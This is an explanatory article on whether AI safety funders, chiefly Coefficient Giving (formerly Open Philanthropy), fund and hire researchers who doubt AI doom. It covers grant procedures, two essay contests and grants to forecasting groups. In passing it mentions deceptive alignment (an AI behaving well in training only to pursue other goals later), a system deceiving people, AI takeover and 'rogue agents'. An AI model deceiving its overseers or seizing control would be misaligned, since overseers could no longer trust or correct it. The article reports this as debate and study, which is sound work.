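# Does AI safety philanthropy fund and hire researchers who doubt AI doom?

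## Who pays for AI safety research, and who counts as a doubter?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing severe harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. AI companies employ some of the researchers, but much of the rest of the field (independent laboratories, think tanks, training programmes and university groups) depends on philanthropy, most of it from a few donors. These donors give largely because they take seriously what people in the field call AI doom, in which AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some researchers think doom is very unlikely, and others reject a main premise of the argument for it. People in the field disagree about whether these doubters are treated fairly when they apply for the donors' money or for jobs it funds.

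### The funders

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose foundation is Good Ventures. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the couple's fortune supplied most of the $7 billion the organisation has given away across all causes.

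The other established funders are much smaller. The amounts below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest whose compilers describe many of their numbers as best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Whose money | AI safety giving | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Good Ventures, plus other donors | $400M in 2025, $1B expected in 2026 | Staff find and investigate candidates, then recommend grants |
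| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60M in 2025, $350M expected in 2026 | Advisers recommend grants to each donor; staff also run a few funds of their own |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35M in 2025, $30M expected in 2026 | Panel members rate applicants in a periodic round, and software combines the ratings |
| Manifund | Donors on an open web platform | $6M in 2025, about the same in 2026 | "Regrantors" each make their own choices, in public, sometimes within days |
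| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | Donations from the public | About $3M a year | Fund managers award grants of $5,000 to $200,000, mostly to individuals and new projects |

These funders serve rather different applicants. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 and Coefficient made 226 that it has published, but the average grant was about $26,000 at Manifund and nearly $1.8 million at Coefficient. SFF falls between them, and *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* lists 89 organisations in a round of $34 million, 86% of it for AI. Someone who wants three months' salary to test an idea can therefore apply to several funders, while an organisation that needs several million dollars a year has very few options.

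All the rows of the bulletin, including some funders not in the table above, add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient's share is about 72% of the 2025 total and 56% of the 2026 total. These figures are approximate. Some money is counted twice because one funder on the list gives through another, and Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its 2025 commitments to technical safety, security and field-building at $351 million, which would make its share that year closer to 70%.

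An earlier estimate fits the bulletin's total less well. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times the size of AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for 2024, about as much as the bulletin finds for 2025, even though Coefficient and Longview both more than doubled their giving between those years. Presumably the two estimates define the field differently. The ranking of funders doesn't depend on the definition, though. Longview, the second-largest funder in 2025, directed less than a sixth as much money as Coefficient, and Coefficient described its own and Good Ventures' part of the field's philanthropy as "a concentrated share".

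Funding on this scale is also very new. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a history of these donors and the organisations they support, Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's total grants for the field at $330 million by 2023. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. One grant it approved around then, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation named Resolution, was about half the earlier total.

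### Newer money

Coefficient's share falls in the bulletin mostly because other funders are forecast to give more. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025, but the compilers expect it to give about $250 million in 2026. That sum covers what the foundation calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, as well as model safety. Longview's $350 million is the compilers' extrapolation from its first six months. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to increase its giving from about $30 million to $100 million.

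Much larger sums may come from people who work at AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and the founders and staff of Anthropic could soon hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that spending a tenth of that each year would mean roughly $40 billion annually for all causes. These sums depend on both companies completing their planned stock market listings. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that the budget for outside scrutiny of AI companies would then rise and fall with the value of those companies' shares. A growing part of the field's money would also come from people who had made a career of building AI, and nobody knows yet whether they will be more generous to doubters than a Facebook co-founder has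 been.

Governments have so far mattered more as employers than as a replacement for donors. Britain, the United States and several other countries have set up AI safety institutes, though Berger says they have struggled to keep staff. For example, Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was previously chief scientist of the British institute.

New donors have made less difference than their number suggests to an applicant whom Coefficient Giving turns down. In 2025 Coefficient directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice as much as the year before, out of a total of more than $1 billion for all causes. Those donors have their own preferences, but the same staff choose which grants to put in front of them. Lightcone Commons, a fund that started in 2026, got its first money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the LTFF, all of them already on the list of funders.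 A doubter who wants a second opinion needs a funder that forms its own view of the application, and only some funders do. People have complained before that this discourages criticism.

### How a grant comes about

Take a researcher who wants two years of money to study AI policy, and follow the request through Coefficient.

Coefficient Giving's staff identify most grantees themselves and only occasionally invite open applications, according to its *Grantmaking Process*. One open call, for AI governance, ran until January 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* asked applicants for a short expression of interest that would take no more than an hour to write, and staff aimed to reply within three weeks. Those who passed then wrote a full proposal, which staff expected to take two to six hours. Most applicants could expect no feedback if they were rejected. Coefficient said it closed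 the call because it wanted staff to spend more time finding and filling gaps themselves. This makes it more useful for a researcher to know the staff already.

If a staff member (the "investigator") likes what they hear in a first conversation, they usually write a short memo to a senior colleague. The investigator then looks into what the work would achieve, what could go wrong, and what grants of different sizes would buy. This investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, though complicated cases take four to six months. A longer memo then goes to the investigator's manager and senior leadership, and Coefficient decides on the grant.

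In 2026 Coefficient Giving shortened its grant approval procedure, so a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. A sympathetic investigator can now get an unusual grant to a doubter through with little resistance, but if the investigator is unsympathetic, there is hardly anyone else in the process to notice.

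At this stage Coefficient has decided to recommend a grant, but it doesn't usually pay the grant itself. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists the legal entities that do, among them the Good Ventures Foundation, donor-advised funds (accounts at outside charities from which a donor recommends gifts) and an affiliated public charity. The paying entity carries out legal checks, formally approves the grant and then sends the money. In 2024 the median wait for payment was 22 days for an American nonprofit and 76 days for a university abroad.

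Donors almost never reject a grant after Coefficient approves it. More than 99.5% of approved grants are funded, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* adds that if one payer falls through, there is almost always another way to pay.

The donors do influence grants, but earlier in the process. Tuna chairs the board of the company that employs the grant investigators, and Moskovitz is a member. Tuna recounts in a piece published by Stanford PACS, Stanford University's centre for the study of philanthropy, that Good Ventures never hired its own foundation staff. She and Moskovitz instead helped create what became Coefficient. Coefficient Giving acknowledged in 2025 that Good Ventures passes up some opportunities that the staff consider outstanding, and gave certain conservative policy groups as an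 example of a poor fit. Staff who know what a donor won't fund can take such a proposal to someone else or not pursue it, and neither choice changes the 99.5% figure.

A grant normally appears in a public database within a few months of payment. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that a few grants stay private to protect the grantee, and that the short summary pages once published for most grants ended in mid-2025. The LTFF's records have also become briefer. *EA Funds has a public grants database* announced a list of projects and payouts to replace the reports in which fund managers explained their reasons. A larger gap in the public record is the absence of refused applications.

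The investigator checks in with the grantee about every six months. As the money runs out, Coefficient investigates again, reviewing progress so far and the case for another round. In the governance call, a first grant was typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, so a new organisation could be making its case again not long after hiring its first staff.

### Four kinds of doubt

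People in the field often sum up their view of the danger in one number, p(doom), their stated probability of AI doom. The number depends heavily on the question. In 2023, Paul Christiano, who once led safety work at OpenAI, published several estimates, including 22% for an AI takeover and 46% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Either could be quoted as his p(doom), so two people's figures are comparable only if they answered the same question over the same span of time.

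A low p(doom) is the plainest kind of doubt. In 2023 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, wrote that he saw about a 2% chance that the current race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. A low estimate is not in itself a reason to ignore the problem. Berger describes the original case for funding the field as "a low probability, but a really big outcome".

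Someone can also doubt that human-level AI is close. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, wrote a long forecasting report for her employer. Its median date for transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) was around 2050, though she later moved the date earlier. Forecasting a date 30 years away did not make her a sceptic about the danger, because a late date mostly affects what is urgent.

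Whether alignment is tractable, meaning whether researchers can get advanced AI to do what people intend, is a separate question. Campos and Schiff describe a split that opened around 2015. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to study the risk, thought the technical problem was extremely hard and expected AI capabilities to jump suddenly. Christiano, Dario Amodei (now head of Anthropic) and Holden Karnofsky thought the problem was less intractable and expected more gradual progress, which would leave time to learn from experiments. Someone can hold this more optimistic view without having a low p(doom), as Christiano's 22% shows. Karnofsky went on to run Open Philanthropy's AI programme, so the dominant funder started out on the more hopeful side of this question, which is part of why some of the most worried researchers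 also have grievances.

The last kind of doubt is the view that faster AI progress is worth some added risk, which is more about values than facts. Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* did much to make AI risk widely known, argued in a 2026 paper that even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting if one counts only the interests of people now alive. He reasons that they will all otherwise die of something, and that superintelligent AI might prevent many of those deaths. A person could accept this argument whether their p(doom) is 2% or 30%.

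"Doubter" usually means somebody who gives doom a low probability or rejects a main premise of the argument for it. Aaronson's estimate makes him a doubter in this sense, but Cotra's date alone doesn't make her one. An "optimist" is a doubter who expects advanced AI to go well, and a "pessimist" thinks doom is likely unless AI development changes course. It helps to distinguish the four doubts because a funder has a different reason to care about each. Coefficient has a team that plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, and a researcher who expects it in 2060 is unlikely to get money for that work. But the head of Coefficient's AI and biosecurity grantmaking considers most of the portfolio worthwhile even if AI takes much longer. A funder that aims to reduce catastrophic risk has an obvious reason to refuse a project meant to speed up AI, even if a pessimist proposes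 it.

### What would count as a disadvantage

A doubter is at a disadvantage if they are less likely to get a grant or job than an equally good applicant with a higher p(doom). For example, a researcher who puts doom at 1% is at a disadvantage if that estimate makes them less likely to be funded than someone with an equally good record and proposal who puts it at 50%. The number of doubters among grantees doesn't show whether this happens. There may be few because few applied, and even if there are many, they may have had to be better than everyone else to get funded.

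The difference could arise before funders read any applications. People who think the risk is tiny have less reason to spend their careers on it, so many will never apply. That is self-selection, and funders haven't treated them unfairly. Other doubters might want to do the work but not apply because they expect, perhaps wrongly, to be rejected. An outside observer can't tell these two groups apart.

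Selection is hard to judge because it depends on what counts as "equally good". The governance call asked whether each project had a plausible strategy for reducing catastrophic risk from AI. Someone who considers that risk negligible would struggle to write one with conviction, although the call also welcomed work that tested the evidence for important claims about the risk, which a doubter might do very well. Another criterion was "strategic judgment". A reviewer who is sure that the danger is large may see an applicant's doubt as poor judgment, and then sincerely report having chosen on quality alone. Coefficient Giving told applicants that familiarity with its outlook would probably help them, but also that it expected many strong applicants to disagree with most of its staff.

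A grantee has more to lose when seeking renewal than when first applying, because by then it has salaries to pay. If its results weaken the case for worrying about AI, it has to ask for more money from people who gave because they were worried. Even if the funder would readily renew, the grantee doesn't know that in advance and may soften or omit a conclusion.

Managers at grant-funded organisations and AI companies decide who leads a team and whose research agenda gets computing time. A doubter could get hired easily and still never be put in charge of anything, and no grant database would record it.

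## What do funders say about paying people who disagree with them?

On 14 November 2024 Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance and policy, posted a list of corrections on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of the field's funders and grantees write. He thought people around him increasingly misunderstood what his organisation funded and why. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), he said it was fine for grantees to disagree with the funder, and wrote, "We've funded hundreds of people who disagree with us in a major way". He meant disagreements about fundamental premises of Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks, including whether AI poses such a risk at all.

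Nobody outside the organisation can check this number. Muehlhauser linked to one example and gave no list, and the public grants database lists each grant's purpose but not the grantee's beliefs. He also didn't say whom he was counting. If he included everybody who works at a funded organisation, a few dozen large grants would be enough to reach the hundreds. Some of those counted may also be pessimists, since a researcher who thinks Open Philanthropy is far too calm about AI disagrees with it in a major way too. The total is plausible given how many grants Coefficient makes in a year, but the number of doubters among them is unknown.

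In a later comment, Muehlhauser wrote that his own reasoning since 2010 had led him to think that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, probably everyone dies or loses nearly all their power. He is less sure once he takes into account what other thoughtful people believe. So when he funds someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, he is funding someone who is badly wrong by his own reasoning.

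### Why fund someone you think is wrong?

The main reason Muehlhauser gave was that Open Philanthropy didn't know how large the risk from AI was, when the worst might happen, what would help, or whether to worry more about losing control of AI or about a few people using it to seize power. It had therefore put most of its money in this area into training people and basic research rather than campaigns for particular measures. One of his examples was Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI.

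He applied similar reasoning to policy. His colleagues paid many people and organisations to develop ideas and argue about them, and spent almost no time advocating specific policies themselves. The grantees often disagreed with each other, and some pushed for nearly opposite policies. He said a grant didn't mean Open Philanthropy endorsed everything about the grantee or their plans. He also hoped other funders of Good Ventures' size would appear with different strategies, because he thought that would make the field healthier.

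This is a good argument for funding doubters whose research might settle something, but a weaker one for funding doubters who want to act on their doubts. Suppose a think tank is convinced that AI risk is small and wants to campaign against safety rules. A funder that is unsure about the risk but leans towards worry will probably expect the campaign to do harm, so its uncertainty is no reason to fund the think tank. A funder that says it funds people who disagree with it could therefore be funding researchers who do, but few advocates.

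Muehlhauser also warned against reading much into rejections. Open Philanthropy declined the vast majority of opportunities, often because another project took priority that quarter or another funder was a better fit. He said most of the guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. He may well be right, but a rejected doubter who gets no feedback can only guess.

Muehlhauser called Good Ventures one of the most open and flexible AI funders that his organisation advised, but Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that he thought it much less tolerant of critics than the organisation's staff were. When Good Ventures wasn't the right fit, staff could suggest a project to more than 20 other philanthropists, but those donors declined most of the suggestions. The 99.5% figure for approved grants that get paid presumably excludes these suggestions, so a doubter whom the staff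 like but Good Ventures doesn't want has much worse odds than it implies.

### The Future Fund's offer

Two funders offered money for disagreement. The first was the Future Fund. *Change Their Minds, Win Money* (Daily Nous, 2022) reported that most of the fund's money came from the creator of a cryptocurrency exchange, who was Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, September 2022) offered up to $1.5 million for an analysis that changed the fund's beliefs about AI. The fund thought it was a real possibility that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", and equally that it should be focusing on AI even more. Either answer would change how it spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

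The offer was unusually specific because the fund published its current probabilities about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and how far someone had to move them. The probabilities were those of the fund's head, Nick Beckstead. The fund took AGI to mean AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that would transform the world about as much.

| Claim | Fund's position | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
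|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes extinction or drastically limits humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | not offered |

An essay that lowered the fund's estimate from 15% to 12% would not have won the $500,000 prize, but it could still have won one of the smaller prizes, which started at $15,000. The fund also offered $200,000 for any critique of its position that it came to regard as the standard one, even if the critique did not change its probabilities.

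Beckstead and colleagues recognized that entrants could reasonably doubt them as judges, since they had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk and might not admit that it had been a mistake. So they arranged for a separate panel of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, to review the most popular entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly passed over someone, the fund would pay that person as well.

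The fund never ran the test, because FTX filed for bankruptcy that November and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead told entrants that they would very probably not be paid.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy announced plans for its own contest within weeks. In *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2022) explained that people had already put a lot of work into entries for the earlier contest and that his organisation didn't want that work wasted. He stressed that this was a new contest, with less money and different judges.

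The contest opened in March 2023 and closed at the end of May. Open Philanthropy (2023) asked entrants to address either how likely AGI was by 2043 or how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control was if AGI arrived by 2070. The six prizes totaled $225,000, only a little more than the roughly $195,000 the Future Fund had guaranteed to pay even if nobody changed its mind. Open Philanthropy dropped the Future Fund's million-dollar prizes and thresholds.

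A panel of Open Philanthropy employees picked the winners. Two-thirds of the score depended on how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs, in either direction, and a third on how well it clarified the underlying concepts. The judges stayed anonymous so that entrants couldn't tailor their essays to a particular judge's opinions. A commenter on the first announcement had asked for judges from outside effective altruism (the movement that many of these funders and researchers belong to) to check whether it had become an echo chamber, but the rules had no equivalent of the superforecasters.

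Open Philanthropy published the range of the judges' own estimates, which ran from about 5% to about 50% for catastrophe given AGI by 2070, and from about 10% to about 45% for AGI by 2043. The organiser of an earlier survey reported in the forum thread *Question just to double-check* that four Open Philanthropy staff had put the chance of AI drastically reducing the value of the future at 50%, 50%, 35% and 6%. An applicant who puts the risk at 5% would be far below most of the surveyed staff but would agree with at least one judge, so whether they count as disagreeing with Open Philanthropy depends a good deal on who reads the application.

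### What the winners argued

There were 135 submissions. At the end of September Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named these six:

| Winner | Prize | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | $50,000 | Long-term interest rates are low, so either transformative AI is decades away or financial markets are badly wrong about it |
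| Quintin Pope | $50,000 | Human evolution gives no reason to expect AI's abilities to leap suddenly out of control |
| David Wheaton | $37,500 | By default there is less than a 1% chance of "deceptive alignment", in which an AI behaves well in training only so that it can pursue other goals later |
| Zach Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Classes of comparable cases can supply a starting estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe and takeover |
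| Michael Cohen | $25,000 | AI that learns by imitating people is probably not an existential danger |
| Alex Bates | $25,000 | Estimates of AI risk come out lower if one accounts for uncertainty about each step of the argument |

Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) and Good Ventures' page of the same name (2023) both list the $225,000 in prizes as an award made in August 2023. The field's biggest donor therefore counts among its own grants prizes for essays that mostly argue for less worry about AI doom.

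Five of the six winning essays are about risk, and only the interest-rate essay is about timing. Ted Sanders, who had entered *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, was disappointed because he had expected three prizes for each question. His entry, listed on the forum's index page *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, gave a probability far below the judges' estimates, the lowest of which was about 10%. It didn't win, and neither did Marius Hobbhahn's essay, which argued for shorter timelines than Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast. Schukraft described the winning entries as more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, which didn't surprise him in a contest for the best challenges to their views.

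Most of the winners challenged one part of the case for worrying about AI. Cohen's thesis concerns one way of training AI, so a reader could accept it and still fear AI trained in other ways. Wheaton's concerns one route to disaster. Only Freitas-Groff and Bates addressed the overall probability of catastrophe. A prize doesn't reveal the winner's own p(doom), so the six winners aren't necessarily optimists.

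The interest-rate essay is a good example of an argument that even a very worried grantmaker can accept. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish start from the fact that people have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them far richer or to kill them. If investors believed that either was coming soon, they would save less and long-term interest rates would rise. But real interest rates over 30 to 50 years are low. They conclude that transformative AI is probably not coming within that time, or else that markets are radically underestimating it. The worried grantmaker can choose the second option.

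Other people rejected the argument itself. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* argues that a shrewd investor can't get rich by betting on AI arriving soon, because the winnings come when the investor is either dead or too rich to care. Such an investor would spend more now instead, but no single person can spend enough to move interest rates. In a comment on the winners' announcement, Matthew Barnett added that investors who expect AI to help them live much longer might save more, which would push rates down.

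Pope's essay was about the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behaviour fails to keep up. People who expect one often point to human evolution, since our ancestors changed slowly for a long time and then took over the planet. Pope replied that human abilities leapt once each generation could pass a lot of knowledge to the next, and that AI training isn't held back as evolution was before then. He also considered two other ways AI might improve suddenly and argued that both were manageable. One commenter, Max H, thought this missed the point because a system with roughly human abilities can reflect on its own training and deceive people, however gradually it got there, so even a small jump at that stage might be enough.

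The choice of Bates' essay surprised several readers, partly because of how it averaged people's answers. If one person puts a risk at 1% and another at 50%, the ordinary average is about 25%. Bates used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 9%. Zach Stein-Perlman said the essay's headline figure should have been the ordinary average, 9.7%. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, defended the averaging but criticised Bates for treating people's answers about each stage of the argument as independent, instead of working out each person's overall estimate before combining them. This matters because someone who finds one stage likely will often find the others likely too.

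### Did anyone change their mind?

In the first comment under the announcement, Chris Leong wrote that the winning entries seemed to suggest Open Philanthropy would now be less worried, and asked by how much. Schukraft replied that the organisation had no single view to change, and that even among the judges he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". Another reader then asked whether any individual judge had changed an estimate, and how. The announcement gives only the prizes and the judges' reasons for caution about them.

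The judges' reaction is what one would expect from careful people as well as from closed-minded ones. Suppose a judge put catastrophe at 30%, with a third of that coming from the sharp left turn. If Pope had persuaded this judge completely, the estimate would have fallen only to about 20%, and partial persuasion would have moved it by a few points. But an outsider can't tell this judge from one whom no argument could have moved. The Future Fund's rules would have made it easier to tell them apart, with a published number for each claim and outsiders to say when it should have shifted. Open Philanthropy published a wide range for a group of unnamed people, which would look much the same whether they had all changed their minds a little or not at all.

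Schukraft also warned readers not to treat the prizes as endorsements. The judges had sometimes found one argument in an essay much more convincing than the rest, and had sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected, because clear arguments are easier for others to respond to. He said a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners, and he didn't want researchers to take the essays as a guide to which directions Open Philanthropy found most promising. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that, with all these caveats, nobody could tell which points the judges had found useful.

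The warning about research directions probably matters most to a doubter hoping for a grant. Open Philanthropy could admire an essay and pay for it, yet have no interest in funding two more years of the same work.

### A prize is not a salary

The money was modest by the standards of the field. The interest-rate essay won $50,000, or about $17,000 for each of its three authors if they shared it equally. The entire prize pool was about one year's funding for a small organisation under Coefficient's later governance call. Entrants also had to do the work before they knew whether they would be paid, and at least 129 of the 135 submissions earned nothing. That suits someone who already has a job, but it doesn't give a researcher who is deciding whether to leave one any assurance of next year's income.

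Prizes can still lead people to produce work they otherwise wouldn't. A forum user called porby, who had a part-time grant for AI safety research, said he would almost certainly not have written his Future Fund entry without the prize or some other payment, and that he took the time from his other work. He also noticed that a competition gave him a reason to withhold information so that his entry would seem more original, though he published it anyway.

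Another reason the contest is a poor guide to ordinary grants is that it was designed to favour disagreement. An essay that confirmed what the judges already thought would have scored badly on the most important criterion. The governance call could instead put doubters at a disadvantage, because proposals needed a plausible strategy to reduce risk. A funder could therefore run the contest fairly and still disadvantage doubters in the rest of its grantmaking.

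What happens to a dissenter after the prize is better evidence of whether dissent can support a career. Halperin has kept working on his question, and by November 2023 he and his co-authors had turned the essay into an academic paper with some new evidence. By September 2025 he was an assistant professor of economics at the University of Virginia, according to *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* (2025), an episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast. The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so at least one organisation worried about those dangers was willing to give him an hour of airtime. But his university job doesn't depend on a safety funder liking his conclusions, so his success is weak evidence about the prospects of a doubter whose job does.

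At the same time, Open Philanthropy gave a $75,000 prize outside the contest to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on a tournament in which forecasters and experts had debated existential risks. Schukraft called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". Open Philanthropy had already recommended multi-year grants to the institute, so this challenge came from people whose salaries it was helping to pay.

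### Ordinary grants

In the governance call, Coefficient told applicants much the same thing about disagreement as Muehlhauser had said. Since the name change, Muehlhauser has also explained why a group that Coefficient thinks is doing well may still be short of money. The group may want to depend less on Coefficient while other funding is scarce. It may have received a grant recently, or be waiting for Coefficient's staff to find time to review it. Or the extra work may be worth doing but bring less benefit per dollar than Coefficient's other options.

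None of these reasons mentions the grantee's beliefs, but the one about benefit can make those beliefs matter indirectly. To compare projects, someone has to estimate how much each would reduce the risk. A grantmaker who is nearly certain that an alleged danger is real will expect to learn little from a study designed to test it, while one who is unsure will expect to learn a lot. The first grantmaker could therefore turn the study down without holding the researcher's opinions against them.

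Muehlhauser also said, during a hiring round, that much of his team's new capacity would go into what he called active grantmaking, in which staff work out a strategy, find a gap in it, sketch an organisation that could fill the gap and look for a founder. He contrasted this with responding to applications, which as far as he knew was how SFF made nearly all its grants. A doubter can apply to SFF with an idea that nobody there has thought of. When Coefficient's staff design a project themselves, they start from their own view of the problem, and they are unlikely to approach a founder who thinks that view is wrong.

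Grantees may also adjust to a funder that isn't trying to influence them. In *Managing Funder Grantee Dynamics Responsibly*, Open Philanthropy admitted that when its staff suggested an activity, the grantee would occasionally return with a major proposal to do it, even while believing, for good reasons, that it was a bad idea. Open Philanthropy still thought it should be open about its likes and dislikes. Its remedy was for staff to say explicitly when something was only a passing thought and that they would prefer the grantee to follow its own judgment. It also asked readers for better ways to communicate this.

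## How much money has gone to forecasting groups and skeptical research?

Muehlhauser gave Epoch AI as an example of the research his organisation, Coefficient, paid for because it was unsure about the risk. Coefficient has also funded AI Impacts, which studies AI's future and surveys AI researchers about it, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people can predict events, including unprecedented disasters. Any of the three could find that AI is advancing more slowly or is less dangerous than Coefficient's staff believe, so the grants to them are a reasonable first check on what Coefficient says about disagreement.

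Coefficient made these grants, most of them under its old name:

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| Epoch AI | February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" |
| Epoch AI | April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| Epoch AI | April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| Epoch AI | March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI |
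| Epoch AI | April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| Epoch AI | March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of AI data centres |
| Epoch AI | July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | $32,000 | General support |
| AI Impacts | 2018 | $100,000 | General support |
| AI Impacts | November 2020 | $50,000 | General support |
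| AI Impacts | June 2022 | $364,893 | General support |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | $620,000 | General support for two years |
| AI Impacts | By March 2024 | $345,000 | Survey of experts on AI progress |
| FRI | December 2022 | $6,305,675 | Science of forecasting, over three years |
| FRI | March 2023 | $150,000 | Project for forecasters who disagree about AI risk |
| FRI | 2023 | $75,000 | Prize for its report on a 2022 tournament |
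| FRI | Various | $1,589,850 | Four smaller projects |
| FRI | February 2025 | $10,080,000 | General support for three years |

The nine grants listed in Epoch AI's *Funders* total about $47.8 million, more than half of it from 2026. Sources differ slightly on dates, and Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* dates the April 2024 grant to February 2025. The six grants to AI Impacts in Open Philanthropy's database total $1.5 million. FRI's awards total $18.2 million, not counting money Open Philanthropy gave in October 2021 for planning work by Philip Tetlock, the institute's chief scientist.

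That is about $67.6 million for the three groups over ten years, roughly a sixth of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025 alone. How much of it paid for sceptical work depends on how each group spent it.

### Epoch AI

Epoch AI says its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and it calls itself "decidedly neutral". It doesn't lobby or recommend policies. If a government wanted to regulate every AI model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, Epoch might estimate how many developers the rule would cover. It might also point out that the threshold would have to rise over time to keep that number small, but it wouldn't say whether the rule was a good idea.

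Skeptics can work at Epoch, though it isn't a skeptical organization. About $44 million of Coefficient's $47.8 million to Epoch was general support, which pays the salaries of employees who worry about AI doom and those who don't. This kind of funding gives the funder little say over who studies which question or what they conclude. The disagreement among Epoch's staff became a public dispute in 2025, and Coefficient has kept funding the organization since.

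Epoch's research could support people who expect either slow or fast AI progress, since it studies both what might hold AI back, such as a shortage of training data, and how AI improves with more computing power. Open Philanthropy most directly asked Epoch to examine the funder's assumptions through the $188,558 grant for "worldview investigations," Open Philanthropy's name for research into the big questions behind its grantmaking, such as when transformative AI will arrive.

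Epoch also acknowledges that many of its projects may help advance AI. It says that it chooses projects for what they teach the public, and that some speed up AI development while others slow it down. Coefficient evidently finds this acceptable, though a funder that wants to reduce catastrophic risk might be expected to avoid paying for such work. An application from a group whose goal was faster AI would be a much harder test of Coefficient's tolerance.

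Coefficient provided roughly 96% of Epoch's donated money, based on the donations with amounts on Epoch's list, which leaves out gifts under $70,000. The other donations add up to about $2.2 million, and Jaan Tallinn and his Survival and Flourishing Fund gave more than half of that. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had helped write the Future Fund's prize announcement, gave $200,000 towards a new benchmark (a standard test of what AI can do).

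Epoch has also done paid or collaborative work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and several government bodies. When it considers a partner, it asks whether it will keep full editorial control over anything it publishes. But it says most of its funding still comes from grants and donations. Epoch researchers who doubt AI doom have colleagues who disagree with each other and an employer that doesn't take sides, but their salaries depend heavily on Coefficient.

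### AI Impacts

AI Impacts is much smaller. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, has written influential essays on both sides of the question, including two in the last three months of 2022.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* challenges the argument that superhuman AI will pursue its own goals, that these will be bad, and that the AI will therefore take control of the future. Grace replies that useful AI might not pursue goals single-mindedly, that goals slightly different from ours might do little harm, and that greater intelligence might not be enough to overpower everyone.

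*Let's think about slowing down AI* argues that people who feared AI had been too quick to dismiss slowing it down. Grace points out that societies have held back other valuable technologies, and she doubts that AI developers are trapped in a race.

These essays are more compatible than they might seem, because someone can think the usual argument for doom has serious gaps and still want more time to find out whether it is right. So Grace's work doesn't make AI Impacts a group of doubters. But the first essay challenges the case for worrying about as directly as any in the field, and it came from an organisation that depended on donors who were worried about AI.

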